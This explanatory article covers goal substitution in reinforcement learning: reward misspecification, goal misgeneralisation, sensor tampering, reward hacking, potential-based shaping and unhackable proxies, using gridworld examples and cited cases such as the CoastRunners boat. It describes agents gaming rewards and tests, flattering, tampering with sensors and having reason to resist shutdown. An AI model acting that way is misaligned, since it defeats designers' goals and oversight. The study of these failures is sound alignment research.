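# Goal substitution in reinforcement learning: when an agent pursues a proxy state in place of the intended goal

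## What it means for an agent to pursue a stand-in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts it to do more often whatever earned high scores. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that write code. The people who set up the training want a particular result, such as a finished race or working software. Goal substitution occurs when the trained agent skillfully pursues something else that happened to accompany success during training.

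### A robot, a tap and a plant

In an invented example, a simulated robot starts in the bottom left corner of a floor of five by five squares, carrying an empty watering can. It should water a potted plant in the top right corner. A tap is on the bottom row, two squares to the right of the start.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the robot's square, whether the can is full, and whether the soil is wet. If the tap and the plant stay put, there are 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 possible states. An *observation* is the information the agent receives about the state, which may be incomplete. For example, the robot may be unable to see the soil. The robot has six *actions*: moving in each of four directions, filling the can, and pouring. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. For a world this small, the policy could be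 a table with a hundred rows, but in practice it is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. Let it give 1 at the moment the soil becomes wet and 0 at every other step, and let each run, or episode, end when the soil is wet or after 100 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

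G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. The quickest successful run takes ten actions (two moves, fill, six moves, pour) and has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the robot takes five extra steps, the return falls to about 0.23.

At first the robot wanders at random and waters the plant only by luck. When it does, the training algorithm goes back over the run and makes each action in it a little more probable in the state where the robot took it. In the simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, the adjustment for each step is

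θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy π, α is a small step size, and G is the return from that step onwards. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. The update scales with the return, so a return of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. The formula contains states, actions and the return, but no description of a watered plant. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a positive return, including useless detours, which drop out only because runs without them score higher.

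Many methods train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, a second learned function that estimates the return that will follow each state. The algorithm then makes an action more likely when the result exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely when it falls short.

### Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

The *intended goal* is the state or outcome that the designer wants the agent to bring about. In the grid, it is a plant with wet soil. A *proxy state* occurs alongside the intended goal in some situations but can also occur without it. Examples in the grid include a full can, a robot standing in the top right corner, and a moisture probe that reads "wet". The *success detector* is whatever determines whether the task was done. In a simulation, it can be a line of code that checks the soil directly. Elsewhere, it may be a learned classifier, a suite of software tests or a human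 judge.

Economists recognized the problem with proxies long before it came up in training robots. Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

The usual statement of this warning, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it. That is too strong. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure, as the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out. Goodhart's own case was the money supply, which had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity until policymakers tried to use it to steer them. On the essay's reading, the law concerns proxies for the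 internal states of complex systems, states that nobody can observe directly.

The severity of the collapse also varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose a gardener wants a healthy plant and pays for watering by the litre. Past a certain point, more water might run off, or it might drown the plant. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the two differ by a very large amount. Their analysis assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that when extreme values of both the goal and the discrepancy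 are rare, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect.

Goodhart's law describes what happens when someone optimizes for a proxy. It covers only some cases of goal substitution, because an agent can also come to pursue a proxy that nobody chose as a target.

### Three routes to the wrong goal

Suppose the designer wants to speed up the slow start of training and adds a bonus of 0.2 each time the robot fills its can. Filling the can is a necessary step, but the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly by staying at the tap, emptying the can on the floor and refilling it. With the discount used above, that routine has a return of about 0.85, while going straight to the plant has a return of 0.55, including the bonus. A good training algorithm will find the routine at the tap. This is *reward misspecification*, in which the reward function rewards something other than the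 intended goal.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, since a weak one might never find the loophole.

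Suppose the bonus is removed, so that the reward is exactly right, and the plant stays in the top right corner throughout training. The policies "carry water to the plant" and "carry water to the top right corner" then produce the same actions and the same return of 0.39 on every training run, so the reward favours neither. If the plant is later moved to the top left, a robot with the corner policy fills its can, walks to the top right and pours the water on the bare floor. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the patterns the network learns most easily and on accidents such as its random starting values. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*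 (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in a video game, where an agent that had always found a coin at the far end of the level kept running to the end after the coin was moved.

Both versions let the reward code read the soil directly. Outside a simulation, a designer has to rely on a sensor. Suppose the reward depends on a moisture probe in a drip tray, which sits on the square just below the plant and collects water draining from the pot. The robot can water the plant and wait for the tray to fill, or stop one square early and pour straight into the tray. Stopping early saves a move and raises the return from 0.39 to 0.43. The *reward signal*, the number the robot receives in training, no longer matches what the reward function was meant to give. *Reward tampering* means raising that number by interfering with the process that produces it, including the sensors.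 Krakovna and colleagues observe that any task specification has some physical form, in a computer's memory or in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to change it.

Tampering is arguably a form of misspecification, since the designer of the drip tray wrote a bad reward function that rewards a wet probe. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering among the problems of specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) runs into a similar difficulty when it separates flawed rewards from environments with loopholes, because rewards and environments specify a task jointly and the boundary is fuzzy. It draws the distinction on practical grounds, since the two problems need different fixes, and the same holds for the robot. The designer can stop the habit at the tap by deleting the bonus, and the habit at the tray by moving the probe into the pot without changing the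 rule.

| Route | Reward in training | Reward in new situations | Intended goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification (filling the can over and over) | High | High, while the stand-in is still available | No, often from training onwards |
| Goal misgeneralisation (watering the empty corner) | High | Low | Yes in training, no afterwards |
| Reward tampering (wetting the probe) | High | High, while the agent can reach the sensor | No, though the record shows success |

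Langosco and colleagues note that misspecification produces unintended behaviour that earns high reward, whereas a misgeneralising agent earns low reward on the function that trained it. But a misspecified reward can agree with the intended goal throughout training and diverge from it only later. The agent's history then looks much like misgeneralisation until someone computes the reward in the new situation. Many agents receive no reward after training, so someone has to compute it deliberately.

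Someone who sees only the reward cannot tell whether an agent has succeeded, exploited a misspecified reward, or tampered with the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward, and treats a rise in reward without an improvement in those metrics as the warning sign. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for covering users with a signal hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low.

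### What "pursue" commits a writer to

An agent pursues a state when it acts capably to reach that state and adjusts to obstacles along the way. Low reward in a new situation does not prove that an agent has the wrong goal. Suppose two robots are trained to water a plant in a corner, and the plant is then moved. One spins on the spot and scores zero, but it is not pursuing anything. The other also scores zero, but it is pursuing the corner, because it walks around boxes placed in its way and, when started from another square, still finds the tap, fills the can and carries the water to the same bare patch of floor.

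Shah and colleagues define pursuing a goal by behaviour alone. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent can be viewed as performing that task well there without further training. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, as watering the plant and reaching the top left corner both fit the robot's. The agent need not represent the goal internally or "desire" it. To say that an agent pursues a stand-in, Shah and colleagues also require that it be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues don't require this. If a wall seals off the top left corner, the robot's failure to water a plant there is a failure of capability.

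Langosco and colleagues measured goal-directedness by comparing two explanations of a path through a grid world: that it came from an agent trying to reach some square, or that it came from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the probability of the first explanation was 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, it was 0.0674. The method needs a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Their definition of misgeneralisation also requires that reward in the new setting be "low", but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define the word. In the plant world, the gap between 0 and 0.39 makes it clear that the reward is low, but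 an agent that does somewhat worse than hoped in a complicated environment is harder to classify.

Some researchers use "goal" in a stronger sense than the behavioural one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals when it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper treats how far existing networks do this without an explicit planning component as an open question. Saying that an agent "pursues" a state in the weaker, behavioural sense implies nothing about whether it plans in this way or has inner experience.

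Even the weaker sense matters when repairing an agent. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving its model of the world will probably make it less clumsy in new places. But if its model of reward is skewed, the same improvement can make things worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### The several meanings of "reward hacking"

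The term "reward hacking" causes confusion in this literature, and its strictest usage is mathematical. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies it to cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The bonus at the tap fails this test because switching from watering the plant to repeatedly filling the can raises the proxy return from 0.55 to 0.85 and lowers the true return from 0.39 to 0.

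Other papers use "reward hacking" more broadly or distinguish it from specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* treats the two as synonyms, using Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and uses reward hacking to emphasise the exploitation of a reward signal or an evaluation mechanism, such as a set of software tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reward hacking for behaviour that models learn during training and specification gaming, its own subject, for what they do in deployment.

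The most useful distinction comes from the LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. It separates exploiting a misspecified reward, which happens in training, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given to it in words. The two often coincide, but either can occur alone. A language model may learn to flatter because its training rewarded flattery, without cheating on any task. A model may also learn to write code that passes the tests without working correctly, even though its training rewarded only correct results.

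The evaluation organisation METR uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on tasks. In a footnote that a commenter quotes under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR adds that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's evaluations, and takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training. The post's author replies that this is one plausible cause among several. That seems right, because watching a trained model cheat does not reveal what its training rewarded.

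From here on, "reward hacking" means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The robots at the tap and the drip tray are reward hacking, but the robot in the empty corner is not, because it earns no reward there. A deployed model that cheats on a test is gaming a task rather than reward hacking if the score is not used for training, though it may have learned to cheat through reward hacking during its training.

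## When a step towards the goal is rewarded as the goal

The bonus for filling the can was sensible because, without it, the robot in the plant world learns nothing until it first waters the plant by luck. If an untrained robot picks among its six actions at random, the chance that its first ten actions are one of the fifteen quickest successful runs is 15 in 6¹⁰, or about one in four million. Slower successes are much more common, because the floor is small and the robot has 100 steps. But in a task that needs a few dozen actions in the right order, an agent could act at random almost indefinitely without succeeding once.

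Rewards this sparse are common outside toy problems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place. Even when the arm succeeds, a single late reward gives little indication of which movements mattered. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*. The designer adds a term F to the task's own reward R and trains the agent on R + F, while still judging it by R alone.

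Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal" (quoted in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*).

### A boat race and a bicycle

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post about an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and trained the agent on it.

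The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe the points for the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That is a fair description of their effect, although the points were already part of the game and OpenAI had not added them as a training aid. For a human who already wants to win the race, the targets lie along the way and the score is a decent record of progress. The agent did not start with that goal, and nothing in its reward gave it a reason to race.

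In the other classic case, the designers did add the bonus themselves. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling off will rarely reach a distant goal by luck, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) reproduces in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

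Suppose the goal lies far to the north and the circle has a radius of 20 metres. On the northbound half of each lap, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to the goal and the agent collects a bonus for that progress, then it loses the same 40 metres on the southbound half without a penalty. After a hundred laps, the agent is back where it started but has collected bonuses for four kilometres of progress.

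### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

An obvious repair is to charge the rider as much for each metre lost as it earned for each metre gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the bonus

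F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding up the discounted bonuses over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop that returns to its starting state therefore earns a total bonus of zero. With discounting, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. It is also zero if the run ends in a final state whose potential the designer set to zero. Either way, the total bonus comes to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

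Klassen, whose lecture slides explain the paper, gives the example of a short path to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. With a naive bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. An agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. If potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the successive squares replace the bonus, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back loses 4, made up of 3 points of potential and 1 for the step. Each round trip then loses 2, the same as with no bonus.

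The same method removes the robot's incentive to keep filling and emptying the can at the tap. Let the potential be 0.2 while the can is full and the soil dry, and 0 in every other state. With γ = 0.9, filling the can adds a reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the robot empties it on the floor one step later, it loses 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.18, so the loop adds no net reward. A robot that carries the water to the plant also loses the bonus. It loses 0.02 on each of the six moves with a full can and 0.2 when it pours, and after discounting these losses add up to the 0.18 it gained at the tap.

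| Behaviour | Return without a bonus | With 0.2 for each filling | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry water to the plant | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Fill and empty the can over and over | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The general proof takes two lines. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

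Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is an average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action without the bonus is still the best action with it. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

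Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus not of this form may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Designers can still use this form to reward milestones. In one of their experiments, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags it had already collected. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, meaning the best return available from it. An agent with that potential would hardly need to look ahead, but a designer who already knew those values would have little reason to train it.

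The theorem guarantees only that a potential preserves the best policy for R, so a potential can't correct a flawed R. Adding one would not have stopped the CoastRunners agent from circling, because the game's own score already rewarded circling. Someone would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race.

The guarantee also concerns the policies that are best in the long run, which training does not necessarily find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent off with different estimates of how good each state is. A bad potential can therefore slow the agent down, and even a good one may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run and found that it learned only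 marginally faster, although the results were less sensitive to the size of the bonuses. Most successful work on robots has used plain bonuses, which lack the guarantee.

The classical result also requires the potential to stay fixed. Bahrpeyma points out that many current systems revise their bonuses during training, and that memories of past experience, learned value estimates and automatic rescaling of rewards all complicate the result. Time limits can also matter. If an undiscounted run stops after 100 steps, the term Φ(s_T) stays in the sum, and the agent gains by being in a state with high potential when time runs out.

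### A small reward for the means

Potential-based shaping pays for a *change* in how promising things look. It is easy to pay for the promising state itself instead, and Marklund and colleagues show how badly that can go. In their notation, r(s) is the reward a person attaches to a state for its own sake. The value V*(s) is how much reward the best policy goes on to collect from that state, over and above its long-run average. A full watering can has no reward of its own but a high value. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if it is a blend of the two:

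c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

The constants c > 0 and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which don't affect how policies rank. The degree of conflation is β, where 0 < β ≤ 1. If β = 1, the designer is rewarding only prospects.

The example from Marklund and colleagues has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there, *move* has only a small probability ε of succeeding at each step. When it succeeds, it takes the agent to a middle state with reward −1. Another *move* takes the agent to the goal, which gives a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state and has to wait again. It can stay in the common state or the middle state indefinitely, but it cannot stay at the goal. Marklund and colleagues call the middle state the instrumental goal because it is a means of reaching the last state, which they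 call the terminal goal.

Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then spends one step in the middle state and one at the goal, so a full round averages 102 steps. Its average true reward is (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest any policy can achieve. Now suppose the proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except in the middle state, where it is M/20 = 5 instead of −1.

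| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | (5 + 100)/102 ≈ 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Move to the middle state and stay there | 5 | −1 |

An agent trained on the proxy should stay in the middle state forever, which gives it an average true reward of −1, the lowest any policy can get. The proxy gives 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for being in the middle state, but the agent can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps. The goal reward therefore averages roughly 1 point per step, while staying in the middle earns 5.

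With these numbers, staying in the middle state is the better policy whenever its reward exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99, so a reward of 5 is more than enough. That threshold is less than a hundredth of the reward at the goal. By the definition, the proxy with a reward of 5 has a degree of conflation of about 0.06, and anything above about 0.02 would make staying better.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that earns the most proxy reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². These bounds are cautious, since for β = 0.06 they require M to exceed 2,500, while the worked example already fails at M = 100.

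The result depends on measuring success by the average reward over an endless run. An agent that discounts future rewards heavily would escape the trap. With γ = 0.9, staying in the middle is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, but moving on is worth at least 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 500 and cycling only about 203, so the more far-sighted agent behaves worse in this environment and stays in the trap.

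The value function is the ideal potential in the theorem of Ng and colleagues. Rewarding an agent for differences in this potential does not change the best policy, since an agent that stays put gains no potential. But if the agent is rewarded for being in a state according to its value, the same function can lead to the worst policy available. Marklund and colleagues also discuss work by Knox and others on a related reward, the *advantage*, which measures how an action compares with the best one available. A reward equal to the exact advantage preserves the best policies, but when Knox and others trained agents on learned approximations of it, the agents did poorly in a set of tasks.

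Theorem 1 applies only to this one small environment, unlike the general theorems about proxy rewards, and Marklund and colleagues leave a broader version to future work. They also think their definition is too strict for real settings, where a flawed reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They expect two conditions to carry over: states with high reward must be hard to visit often, and the agent must be able to visit some states with high value but low reward as often as it chooses.

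In one hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient practises resisting a compulsion such as handwashing, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A proxy reward learned from the transcripts of human therapists would probably reward the short abstentions, since they are signs of progress. But a cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the system could collect more by prompting one-minute abstentions indefinitely. A company that noticed this would fix it, as Marklund and colleagues say, but might then find the system stuck on some other intermediate step.

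They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If people want a system to switch itself off but give it some reward for each step towards doing so, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

An agent can also learn to treat a step towards the goal as the goal when the step itself isn't rewarded. For example, agents rewarded only for opening chests have learned to collect keys they had no use for.

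### How people's choices mix means with ends

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going round in circles. In *reward learning*, a network learns the reward function from people's judgements, so there is no hand-written bonus. But people can still make the same mistake when they judge, by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal.

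Marklund and colleagues begin with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and is thinking of her health. To help her, it should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

The standard method asks people to compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and fits a reward function r̂ to their answers. It assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

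exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂))

where Σ₁ r̂ and Σ₂ r̂ are the total rewards within each clip. The formula resembles the one behind chess ratings, with clips in place of players. It leaves no room for what happens after a clip ends. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the gap with a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. On the standard assumption, a person should be indifferent between any two clips in which the robot fails to reach the treasure. Real people will prefer the one in which it gets closer. The fitting procedure can explain that preference only by giving more reward to squares near the treasure.

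Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues makes this exact in a simple case, where each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and people judge a step by the reward it collects plus the value of the state where it ends. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. With enough data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example, where the trained agent earns −1 under much milder conditions than before. At ε = 0.01, M only has to be greater than about 1.01.

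Longer clips contain more actual reward, so they lead to a mixture of reward and value. Even a slight mixture can be enough to do the damage, so longer clips may not prevent it. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed fitting a reward function and a value function to people's choices together, so that the value function can account for the anticipation. Marklund and colleagues think this kind of method may never separate the two perfectly.

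### The ladder and the window

Experiments with learned rewards have produced agents that get stuck just short of the goal. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari video games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated an expert's play, then learned from a reward model, a neural network fitted to comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds (25 steps) long. The fullest version used 6,800 comparisons per game. Normally the team kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model as the agent improved.

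To test the quality of a finished reward model, researchers took one from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have made learning easier, since the reward model was fully trained from the start. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The model's predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed.

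In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues, who studied the team's video, report that the learned reward was high while the agent moved up the ladder. The situation fits their two conditions well. The agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely, but it can't return to a completed level for more reward.

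In Private Eye, the player is a detective, and a suspect hides behind a window. The agent paced left and right below the window, which earned it reward from the learned reward model but no points in the game. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the model had probably learned to reward almost catching the suspect. They treat this as a separate fault from conflation.

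Their reading of the ladder is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. They argue that conflation arises because people judge a clip by where it seems to lead. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, though, a program compared the clips by the true game score, regardless of where they seemed to lead. The frozen models probably came from those experiments, because the team chose each one from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. The reward on the ladder may have come from a network generalising poorly from a few thousand clips. It may also have come from the clips of expert play. Some runs added automatic labels that ranked these clips above clips of the early agent, and an expert on the way to the key climbs the ladder whether or not the climb scores points.

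The runs with human labels are better evidence that people mix means with ends. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They did better only in Beamrider, where the annotators' informal shaping probably helped. Some of the shortfall in Montezuma's Revenge had other causes, including labelling errors and the annotators' habit of marking down clips in which the character died, although the game score does not penalise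 death.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that continued human feedback during training is effective against reward hacking in these games. Once an agent starts to loiter on a ladder, clips of the loitering appear in the comparisons, and annotators can rate them lower. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, which is good evidence that new labels can correct flaws in the reward model that an agent exploits. The result is less reassuring about errors in the labels themselves, since the reward pits formed while annotators were still providing labels.

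### Novelty bonuses

Designers who don't know which steps lead to the goal sometimes reward the agent for finding anything new. This bonus is supposed to fade as the environment becomes familiar, but *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it may not fade in noisy environments, because some methods fail to distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what is random. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an agent that received a bonus for visiting places where it could not predict what came next, and became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. Genuine novelty can also keep an agent from finishing its task if there is enough of it. In an example from the blog post *Goal Hijacking*, with γ = 0.99, an endless bonus of 0.2 per step is worth 20, so the agent does better to keep exploring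 than to collect a single reward of 10 that ends the episode. The post recommends bonuses that run out, while *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* converts novelty bonuses into a potential-based form, which leaves the best policies for the original task unchanged.

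## How far a stand-in reward can be optimised before it fails

In the three-state example, a proxy reward that was wrong in only one state led to the worst policy available. Most designers cannot write a reward without errors, so they need to know when a higher proxy return also means a higher true return, and how long this holds during training.

### Proxies that never mislead

The strictest test is unhackability, which the bonus at the tap failed. Skalse and colleagues define it relative to a set of policies. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under the true reward and the proxy, the pair of rewards is *hackable* when the set contains two policies π and π′ with

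J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Some incomplete rewards are unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two combinations. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner prefers.

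This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases. Either one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order.

Suppose a robot that looks after ten plants can follow one of three policies: water all ten each morning, water four, or stay in its dock. The proxy reward is 1 if a photograph shows ten wet pots and 0 otherwise.

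| Policy | Plants watered per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Water all ten | 10 | 1 |
| Water four | 4 | 0 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Water all ten on a random fifth of days, otherwise stay | 2 | 0.2 |

The first three policies form an unhackable set because the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it gives the same reward for watering four plants as for watering none. Adding the random policy in the last row makes the set hackable, because switching to it from watering four plants raises the proxy reward but halves the number of plants watered.

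If a robot earns a reward of 1 for watering all ten plants and 0 for watering none, partial credit b for watering four helps only if b is exactly 0.4. If b is below 0.4, a robot that waters all ten on a random fraction p of days and none on the rest, with p between b and 0.4, earns more on average than one that always waters four, but waters fewer plants. If b is above 0.4 and p is between 0.4 and b, switching from the random policy to always watering four raises the average proxy reward but reduces the average number of plants watered. When b is 0.4, the proxy is just the number of plants watered divided by ten.

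The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two such sums can rank all the policies in a solid region the same way only if they rank policies the same way everywhere. This still holds when considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain solid regions. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets its guarantee by considering only the proxy's best policy and a reference policy.

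The theorem establishes that a harmful switch between policies exists, but training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might undervalue solving climate change, but this matters little because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve it. Still, the theorem shows that a good but imperfect proxy doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe, so a designer has to restrict either the policies or the optimisation.

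### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which harm is certain. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function C rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so all the attributes compete for the same limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world, by any feasible path, until the proxy is as high as possible.

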